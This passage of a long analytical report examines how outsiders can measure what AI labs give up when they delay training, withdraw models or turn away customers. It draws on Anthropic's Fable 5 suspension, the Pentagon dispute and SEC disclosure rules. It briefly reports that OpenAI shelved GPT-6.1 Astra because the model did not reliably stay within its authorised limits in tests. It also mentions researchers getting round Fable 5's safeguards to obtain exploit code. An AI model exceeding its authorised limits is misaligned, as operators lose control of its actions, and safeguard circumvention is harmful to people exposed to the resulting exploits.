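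The most precise figure in that paragraph is "at least six weeks", which leaves a wide range. A move from November to January could be about six weeks (late November to early January) or as long as 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January), so the loss in computing time or sales could differ by a factor of two.

Investors had already been told about the delay. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October stated that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month", as the newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out. Anthropic had therefore made the decision by then, five weeks before most people heard about it. The newsletter's author distrusts almost everything else about the announcement, but believes the company did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. "More than a month" and "at least six weeks" may describe the same plan,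 or the delay may have grown in between.

Amodei described the cost as time lost in a race, and his paragraph includes no sum of money. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the US labs are so close together, and added that they are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a typical lead over a US rival is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Six weeks is also between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

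How much of its lead Anthropic loses depends on what its rivals do in the same weeks. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's proposals. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. The delay may therefore have reduced Anthropic's lead over OpenAI very little, but it may have shortened its lead over Google by the full six weeks. Neither rival publishes the dates of its training runs, so the comparison is guesswork.

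Amodei's essay also states that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the speedup the new one would have given them. If that speedup were 10%, to take an invented figure, they would lose about a day and a half of work each time. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has followed the rule.

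### Did Anthropic pause training or releases?

Some coverage misreported what Anthropic was stopping. Nolan's headline said the company was pausing the release of its next model, and Freedom Bunker's said that Anthropic "halts next model". Mathur's headline said the next model was moving to January, which a reader could take for a launch date. In Amodei's paragraph, January is when pre-training will start, and the finished model would normally go on sale months after that.

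The confusion is understandable because Anthropic was also holding back releases. Freedom Bunker reported that new frontier releases would wait until Anthropic got better at flagging misuse, and Tech Trenches described a hold on the general release of some newer models. The release hold and the training delay were separate decisions. A release hold can cost sales immediately, because the model exists and customers could be paying for it, whereas the training delay costs sales only later. An analyst who treated them as one pause would look for the training delay's losses in the wrong quarter, or blame the delay for sales lost to the release hold.

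Existing models stayed on sale throughout, and Anthropic had released two new ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training some models and be about to use the time and computing for their later training stages anyway. The pause would then be a normal gap between two runs, announced as a sacrifice. The November releases don't settle whether this is true, since nobody outside knows when Anthropic trained those models or what else it had in preparation.

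Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would blow the whistle if Anthropic used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is a good answer to the worry that Anthropic invented the delay, because many employees would know if pre-training had started on time. It is a weaker answer to Archimedes. If Anthropic moved a start date from November to January but had little use for the earlier date, the announcement would be entirely true and a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal. Only someone who knew the company's training plans and how ready it had been in November could tell that the delay had set it back very little.

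### From weeks and staff to money

Weeks lost and staff moved describe what a lab did without, but outsiders would need more information to estimate the forgone revenue. For the weeks, they would need the growth rates of sales with and without the new model, on which the earlier example of a late launch depended heavily. The effect of moving staff is even harder to estimate. Anthropic pays the 100 or more people it moved to safety projects whichever team they are on, so the move leaves its payroll unchanged. It gives up what they would have built on their old teams, which no set of accounts records.

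METR has come closest to measuring anything of this kind at Anthropic. The company invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff, and they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reported. On that estimate, six weeks of full-speed progress on such tasks now equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. Delaying one pre-training run doesn't stop all progress, so the real loss is smaller. But METR published its estimate weeks before Amodei's essay, and it measured the speed of progress rather than the effect of the delay. If METR repeated the exercise in the spring, it might find a dip, which would be the first outside evidence of how much the delay slowed capability gains.

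It is unclear whether evaluators will get that kind of access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because labs have intellectual property to protect. Training schedules and sales forecasts are probably among the information they most want to protect.

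Outside parties have not yet confirmed the inputs or the revenue, and the figures for weeks and head count come from the labs. The White House official knew of a planned delay, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's safeguards, and METR measured Anthropic's speed before the delay became public.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | The start of pre-training for the next model, for at least six weeks |
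| What stayed on sale | Existing models; Astra joined them on 3 September | Existing models, including Astra | Existing models, including two from 9 November |
| Who said so | OpenAI; a White House official knew of the plan to delay Astra | OpenAI, which disclosed the restart 22 days late | Anthropic, in its prospectus and then in Amodei's essay |
| Stated cost | "Great cost and delays"; monitoring equal to about 20% of the inference monitored | A competitive cost | A "very substantial" delay |
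| What outsiders could check | Astra's launch date, but not the delay before it | The Brotli flaw; METR and Redwood reviewed safeguards but had not verified the fixes | METR's earlier estimate of development speed, but not the original start date |

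## What can outsiders see when a lab withdraws or withholds a product?

When a lab takes a model off sale, it starts losing money at once. Its customers notice because a product they were paying a known price for has stopped working, and some of them want refunds. If a lab never puts a model on sale, outsiders see none of these signs. They can only estimate the revenue the model would have earned, and they have no past sales to base the estimate on.

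### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

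The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that other public models could find such flaws too. It later tested this, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

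On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

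Outsiders knew far more about this suspension than about any of the year's training halts. They knew to the minute when the order arrived, both sides confirmed it, and any customer could check by trying to use the model. The two sides disagreed only about the reason. Anthropic thought there was little to fix, but David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said the company had "refused to fix" the weakness, as FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) recounts.

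Although the suspension was visible to outsiders, it is not evidence of Anthropic's intent. The government compelled it, Anthropic objected publicly, and a lab that cared nothing for safety would also have had to obey the order.

### Counting the loss

Refunds look like the easiest part of the loss to count. Anthropic offered prorated refunds to subscribers who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, according to the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, citing users' posts on forums such as Reddit. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) gave the deadline for cancelling. Some US users complained that they had cancelled in time and received no refund. Users in the European Union had more success, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to back out of a digital purchase.

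VTC News gives no total for the refunds, and a total would reveal little about lost sales. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscription plans at no extra charge until 22 June, so a subscriber who hadn't upgraded had paid nothing extra for it. Customers who pay by the token don't need refunds, because their bills fall as soon as they stop using the model. A refund claim that Anthropic turns down costs the user money but not the company.

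Complaints are a poor measure too. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only a week and then charge for use. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that this was less free time than the company had first offered. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that Anthropic extended the free period to 12 July after a backlash online. Someone counting angry posts that summer would have had to separate anger about the government's order from anger about Anthropic's prices.

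The quarterly accounts show no sign of the suspension. Shetti and Basil report in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit* that revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, to $11.56 billion, and 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when revenue grew faster.

A rough calculation suggests why the loss is invisible. If sales grew at a steady rate through the second quarter, Anthropic took in about $3 billion between 13 and 30 June. If Fable 5 would have earned a tenth as much, which is a guess, its sales would have been $300 million. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, the next model down, so if customers sent the same work to Opus 4.8, they would have paid half as much and Anthropic would have lost $150 million. Without that loss, its growth would have been 147% in the second quarter instead of 144%, and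 45% in the third instead of 47%, because the third quarter would have started from a higher base.

The loss may have been smaller than this, since Anthropic had more demand than computing capacity and could use the freed chips to serve customers of its other models. It would have been larger if customers had left for good. The company's count of large customers shows little sign of such departures. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reported that by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier. But that growth could easily hide the loss of a few hundred customers.

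Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter's commentary, also doubts that run-rate revenue would show the effect of the suspension. It argues that three days of access is too short for customers to come to depend on a model, and that two revenue figures taken about two and a half months apart can't isolate what happened in 19 days.

FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, tried to measure the damage by updating its model of Anthropic's finances on 18 June and comparing the results with its forecast from before the order. Its median estimate of run-rate revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models that the order did not affect. Its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Fortune (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic's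 conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* also suggested that the order could make the listing harder. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast, so the harm that most worried outsiders seems not to have occurred.

In the passages of Anthropic's prospectus quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), "material revenue losses" refers to February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A reader could easily connect the phrase to the June suspension instead. Anthropic warns that the June events could harm its reputation, but gives no dollar figure for the suspension.

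### The quieter cost of safeguards

Fable 5's safeguards may have cost Anthropic more than the suspension did. The company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, and it says this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz blames data retention problems and weaker models for the slow third quarter. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* also mentions renewed competition from OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the retention policy caused.

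To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. This makes the product slightly worse for customers, and no one can easily count the sales lost as a result.

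Anthropic chose the retention policy before the government intervened, so the policy is better evidence of Anthropic's intent than the suspension is. It is still imperfect evidence, because Fable 5's safeguards also block distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Some of what Anthropic spends on the safeguards therefore protects its business.

### Mythos Preview had a price but few buyers

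In April 2026, Anthropic held a model back without any government order. It announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing the risk of misuse, at first gave access to only about 40 large technology companies, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

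Outsiders know roughly what Mythos Preview cost, but they can't estimate the lost sales without knowing how many customers would have paid that price. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, which Crypto Valley Journal puts at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, implying that Mythos Preview cost more than $100. Sales of Fable 5 are a poor guide to demand for Mythos Preview because Fable 5 was much cheaper, had safeguards that block some of the most valuable security work, and came out after rivals had had two more months to improve. Anthropic's total revenue doesn't help either, since it more than doubled in the quarter when the company was holding the model back.

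A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. Some evidence supports this. According to Tom's Hardware, the prospectus describes the company as having "consistently" faced a shortage of computing capacity, which presumably includes April. Anthropic also struggled to serve Fable 5 after its return. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that from 20 July the company cut usage limits on its more expensive plans by a third and let subscribers use only half of the reduced limit on Fable 5. Subscribers on cheaper plans got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay by the token. If Anthropic struggled to meet demand in July, it would probably have struggled at least as much in April.

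A lab that is short of chips can ration a model through price and usage limits, as Anthropic did in July, without refusing the customers who would pay the most. The June release is also hard to explain by a chip shortage alone. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they should need similar computing for the same work, yet Anthropic sold one to the public and restricted the other. The main difference between them is the safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, which would have been strange if chips were the only obstacle.

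Misuse risk seems a better explanation for the restriction than a computing shortage, but the shortage made the restriction cheaper. Suppose that an hour on a chip earns $7 serving Opus and would earn $10 serving Mythos Preview. A lab with idle chips gives up $10 for every hour of Mythos Preview it doesn't sell, while a lab whose chips are all busy gives up only $3, because it would have had to take the chip away from Opus. Anthropic could therefore have been sincere about the danger and still have lost much less than the price of Mythos Preview suggests.

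It is much harder to argue that the model wasn't good enough to sell. According to Crypto Valley Journal, its successor, Fable 5, solved 80.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It would be surprising if the earlier model had been unsaleable two months before.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, outsiders had no price or early customers from which to estimate the lost revenue. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so the forgone revenue is whatever customers would have paid for the improvement. The loss also ends once a better successor arrives, and by late October Mowshowitz was looking ahead to a 6.2 version.

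A computing shortage explains little in this case. If the new version needed about as much computing as the old one, customers could have switched to it without OpenAI needing many more chips. The version number is some evidence that the two needed similar amounts, but not proof.

The suspicion that the model wasn't good enough to sell is more serious, because here it overlaps with the safety reason. A business that gives an AI agent access to its email and databases wants the agent to stay within its instructions, so an agent that doesn't is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also had lawsuits and its reputation to think about. It might well have shelved the model even if it had cared only about profit.

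OpenAI deserves some credit for giving an unflattering reason. A lab looking for an excuse to drop a weak model would probably prefer to call it too powerful, which is closer to what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview and would also advertise the model. Test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would help show how much OpenAI gave up. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available that October. OpenAI gave up a chance to retake the lead if GPT-6.1 Astra would have beaten Opus 5.5, but otherwise customers might hardly have noticed the upgrade.

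### What CVS could calculate

In early 2014 the US pharmacy chain CVS Caremark announced that it would stop selling tobacco at its more than 7,600 pharmacies by 1 October. It told investors that it expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year. According to Chain Store Age, $1.5 billion of this was tobacco sales and $500 million was other purchases by tobacco customers. The company's statement, as published by OncoZine, put the annual loss at about 17 cents of profit per share. CVS Caremark expected to lose only 6 to 9 cents per share in 2014, because it would still be selling tobacco for much of the year.

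Outsiders could compare these figures with the size of the company. Analysts expected CVS to report revenue of $132.9 billion and a profit of $4.47 per share for 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes*, so the withdrawal would cost about 1.5% of a year's revenue and 3.8% of a year's profit. Outsiders could also catch mistakes by dividing 17 cents by $4.47, which showed that a Forbes article quoted by PBS was about ten times too high when it equated the 17 cents with 40% of earnings.

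CVS could make the estimate because it had sold cigarettes for years to customers whose habits changed slowly. Without the withdrawal, next year's tobacco sales would have been close to last year's, so past sales were a good guide to what CVS would lose. If CVS had misjudged the trend by 5%, its $2 billion estimate would have been off by $100 million. Fable 5, by contrast, had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling in a quarter. In the earlier example of a late launch, a wrong guess about growth halved the estimated loss.

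The cost of withdrawing an AI model could be measured with precision closer to CVS's if the model had been on sale for a year or more. But many customers would have moved to newer models by then, so the withdrawals that outsiders could measure best would probably be among those that cost the lab least.

The $2 billion was also a gross figure. CVS said it had found opportunities that it expected would offset the effect on profit, though PBS noted that it was unclear what they were. The company's chief medical officer expected a "competitive advantage" in making deals with physicians. Outsiders therefore knew what CVS was giving up but not what it hoped to gain, and by the company's own account, profit might not fall at all. Giving up cigarettes also made the company's new name, CVS Health, much more credible. CVS stopped selling tobacco on 3 September, almost a month early, and adopted the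 name the same day, as Chain Store Age's *CVS Caremark changes name to CVS Health as stores stop selling tobacco* (2014) reported.

### The next model keeps training

A frontier lab that stops selling its current model can keep training the next one, and may even train it faster, because the chips that served the withdrawn model become available. This differs from CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes, since CVS was not developing a more dangerous cigarette. Someone who wants AI development to slow down could therefore see a real, expensive withdrawal that does not slow it at all.

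The June directive may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using the two models. If the government had told Anthropic only to stop selling Fable 5, all its researchers could have kept using the model to build its successor.

A withdrawal could still slow training indirectly if the lab ran short of money, but Anthropic was far from running short. According to Mowshowitz, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, the last full day of the suspension. A loss of $150 million would have been about 0.1% of that.

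## What can outsiders see when a lab turns away customers?

When a lab turns a customer away, unlike when it delays a training run, another party knows about it and may have its own reasons to talk. A software company that loses access to a model has to explain the change to its users, and a government department may want to show voters that it stood up to the lab. The two sides will probably disagree about who was at fault, but outsiders can compare their accounts, and the disputed contract often has a published value.

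### The Pentagon's terms

The best-documented refusal of 2026 involves the US Defense Department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Anthropic won an agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

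On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Two days later, Anthropic replied publicly that it could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

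Outsiders could confirm this without relying on Anthropic, because Trump and Hegseth announced it themselves, angrily and at length. Outsiders could also see that the business was worth having. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reported that within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the case made months of private emails public. They show that Amodei had given the Pentagon much the same reasons he later gave in public, chiefly that Claude was not reliable enough for these uses. A Pentagon memo accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for public relations. The emails make that accusation harder to believe, though a company can be sincere and still enjoy the publicity.

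The refusal is better evidence of Anthropic's intent than the Fable 5 suspension, which the government forced on it. Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty and could have avoided it by signing. But it believed the designation was unlawful, so it may have expected a court to spare it much of the loss.

### From $150 million to billions

Three Anthropic executives described the likely damage in court filings, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs public sector sales, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (a year's income from continuing contracts). The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, wrote that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind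 the Curtain* (2026) gave an even larger figure.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 million over two years | The Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | The court's order |
| More than $150 million a year | Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Ramasamy |
| More than $500 million a year | All the public-sector business Anthropic expected in 2026 | Ramasamy |
| Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Work for the Pentagon | Rao |
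| Multiple billions in 2026 | Anthropic's whole business | Rao |
| Tens of billions over "the coming years" | Direct and indirect contracts | Axios' insiders |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different customers. The smaller ones cover the Pentagon or the public sector. Rao's largest covers every customer, adjusted for how likely each was to take what he called a "maximal reading" of the government's actions. Under that reading, a bank that also works for the military might stop using Claude even for tasks unrelated to defence.

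Rao's total therefore depends heavily on a guess about how cautious other companies will be. Suppose that customers with some link to the military would have spent $15 billion on Claude in 2026 (an invented figure). If customers accounting for 2% of that spending take the broadest reading and leave, Anthropic loses $300 million. If the share is 20%, it loses $3 billion. The court described Rao's projection as a similar range, from hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions.

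At a hearing on 24 March, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The designation covered only work for the Pentagon. Anthropic would still have lost money from any customers who left because they feared the wider ban, but that loss would have come from a social media post that the government did not defend as law.

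Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, wrote that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, another customer paused a $15 million one, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble. A partner switched to a competitor's model for a deployment at the Food and Drug Administration, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected business. These losses and threatened deals add up to about $300 million, but about $280 million of that was business Anthropic had not yet won.

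Those setbacks are the most convincing part of the filings because they involve specific customers and sums. But even if Anthropic lost all of that business, the total would be only about a tenth of $3 billion. The filings came less than two weeks after the order, so more customers could have followed, but any estimate of several billion dollars still depended on a forecast.

### Reasons to name a high figure

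A company seeking a court order has a reason to describe its losses as large. To win a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while the case continues, Anthropic had to show that it would likely suffer harm that money could not later repair. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reported that the company cited the possible loss of billions while urging the judge to act quickly.

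Four days before Anthropic sued, Amodei (2026) reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. This does not strictly contradict Rao, because Amodei was describing what the designation legally required, while Rao was estimating what nervous customers might do anyway. But outsiders would have thought the cost small if they had read only Amodei's statement and enormous if they had read only Rao's filing.

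The filings still deserve some weight. Executives who lie in a sworn declaration risk prosecution, and the government had the chance to dispute the figures. The case also did not depend on the billions, because the judge, Rita Lin, held that the likely violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights was irreparable harm in itself. The executives probably believed their numbers but chose to emphasise the bad outcomes.

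Press reports made the estimate look firmer than it was. BGR wrote that court documents put the possible cost at $5 billion, but the executives' statements listed by The Standard include no such figure. In November, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reported Anthropic as saying that the exclusion had already caused billions in lost business. In March, Rao had written only that the government's actions "could" do so. The Adevărul article added that the claim was the company's own assessment and that no court had set damages.

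### Less than 1% of revenue

By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, government contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. An investor could easily conclude from this figure that the refusal had cost Anthropic almost nothing.

But the dollar value of 1% of Anthropic's revenue rose quickly, so Ramasamy's estimate and the prospectus can both be right. Particle News put the company's annualised revenue at roughly $14 billion in February, and Weiss Ratings put it at more than $65 billion in July. The $500 million that Ramasamy had expected from the public sector would have been about 3.6% of the February figure but less than 0.8% of the July one.

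The prospectus figure also leaves out most of the losses Rao feared. It counts contracts with agencies, so it presumably excludes defence contractors and banks that buy Claude for themselves. Agencies began dropping Claude in February, so the figure may also partly reflect business that had already gone. Because the percentage describes the contracts Anthropic has, it doesn't show how much the refusal cost in lost ones.

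Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. A commentary in Fortune (2026), which sided with the Pentagon on the principle, had already argued in March that the real threat to the company went beyond the contract.

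Nobody outside the company can say how much of that wider loss occurred. Lin issued the injunction on 26 March, before most of the year's sales. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) still described the billions as something Anthropic "fears" and noted that the injunction had limited the immediate effects. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, so the dispute clearly didn't do severe damage to the company. But if it cost Anthropic $1 billion that quarter, growth would have been about 165% without it, and no outsider could have known which rate to expect.

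The loss of the Pentagon's own business is more definite. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on 18 November that the government opposes the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it. If Anthropic eventually wins, some of this revenue could come back.

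All of these figures are also gross, meaning they don't subtract any business Anthropic gained. Some customers may have chosen Claude because Anthropic refused the Pentagon, and the company had no reason to mention them to a judge.

### Customers who did not complain

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, even those operating outside China. An unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the cost was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms five months later, it said publicly that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue. Critics were calling the company unpatriotic at the time, so it had a good reason to mention the sacrifice.

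Both figures came from Anthropic, and no customer seems to have confirmed either. The customers had little to gain by speaking up, since a Chinese-owned company that complained would have drawn attention to its dependence on an American model. Outsiders could read the rule, but they could not see how many customers it affected or how much they had been paying.

The $200 million was a large sum for Anthropic at the time. It would have been about 2% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which Weiss Ratings puts at about $9 billion. The rule may also have protected Anthropic's business, because it makes distillation harder for Chinese labs.

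### OpenAI and Cursor

On 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to cut off its models from Cursor, an AI coding tool, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX had bought Cursor and also owns SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor's product.

Outsiders knew the customer's name, the proposed date and the event that prompted the decision, which is more than they knew about the Chinese-owned companies. The obvious explanation is commercial. OpenAI would lose what Cursor paid for its models, but it would make a competitor's product less attractive, and some of Cursor's users might move to OpenAI's own coding tools. If OpenAI had called the decision a safety measure, outsiders would have seen the same customer lose access on the same date, and they would have had to judge the reason from other evidence, such as the emails in the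 Pentagon case.

### A pause that turned away new customers

None of these refusals was a training pause. Anthropic kept developing new models while it argued with the Pentagon, and neither the rule on Chinese ownership nor the Cursor decision required anyone to stop training.

A lab could halt training and also refuse new customers until training resumed, which would bring part of the cost forward. The lab in the earlier example of a late launch had run-rate revenue of $80 billion and grew 2% a month without a new model. If half of that growth came from new customers, turning them away for six weeks would lower its run-rate by about 1.5%, or $1.2 billion. The loss would begin in the first week, whereas the training delay alone cost nothing until the launch date passed, six months after the halt began.

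A loss of $100 million a month would still be hard to find in the accounts of a company that size. Outsiders would learn more from the customers. Businesses the lab turned away could say what they had planned to spend, competitors would notice them signing up, and a journalist could test the policy by trying to open an account. These checks are much easier than finding out whether a cluster of chips is training a model.

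The policy would cost a lab little revenue if it already had more customers than it could serve, as Anthropic told investors it did. Such a lab might have turned many of them away even without a training pause. It could also use the spare capacity for research, so outsiders would still need separate evidence that training had stopped.

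## What must a listed lab disclose that a private one need not?

When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, it became the first independent frontier lab subject to US disclosure rules for public companies. That June, the newsletter writer itbb had asked in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* whether anyone would notice if Anthropic, once public, slowed or stopped building its next model. The rules give outsiders reliable figures for what a listed lab earned and spent, but much less information about work it put off, and none about the revenue that work would have brought in.

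### The duties that could touch a pause

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces five duties that matter here.

| Duty | What a listed company must publish | Does a training halt trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Yearly results that an outside auditor has checked, and quarterly results that get a lighter review | No, but any change in revenue or expenses ends up in the totals |
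| Management's discussion | Known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income | Yes, if management expects such an effect |
| Risk factors | The main things that make the shares risky | Usually only in general terms |
| Current reports (Form 8-K) | Specified events, in most cases within four business days | Not by itself |
| Fair disclosure (Regulation FD) | Any material information it gives to selected investors or analysts | Only if the company tells some of them first |

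A listed lab must file a current report after certain events, including signing or ending a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, a material cyberattack, a large write-down and the departure of its chief executive. Delaying a training run isn't one of them. A lab that cancelled a large computing contract because of a pause might have to report the cancellation, but it could choose whether to disclose the pause.

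Risk factors are usually vague, but a company can't keep describing something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, partly because the company had told them its risk factors had not materially changed when it already knew of a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network. A lab that wrote "we may delay models for safety reasons" while a delay was under way could face a similar lawsuit.

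Regulation FD stops a company from giving news to selected investors first, but doesn't require it to disclose the news at all. Amodei announced the November delay in a public essay, so every investor could read it at the same time.

None of these duties applies to a private lab, although fraud law also covers sales of private shares. Delaware requires its public benefit corporations, whether listed or private, to report to their stockholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. These corporations include Anthropic and OpenAI's main company. A pause would fit well in such a report, but the law does not require the company to publish the report or include dollar figures.

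### When a company may stay silent

Most of these duties depend on materiality. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts judge an uncertain event by how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

In the earlier example of a late launch, the delay lowered the lab's revenue by 5.6%. SEC staff accept 5% as a first rule of thumb for whether an error in accounts is material, but warn companies not to rely on a percentage alone, so a 5.6% loss would be borderline. But on the day it pauses, the lab doesn't know how large the loss will be, so its lawyers could make a decent case for or against treating the pause as material.

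A company that keeps quiet about a material fact may still be safe from investors' lawsuits. The leading case is *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, among other things. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted strict limits on sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but the company did not discuss them in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that the company should have disclosed the limits as a known trend.

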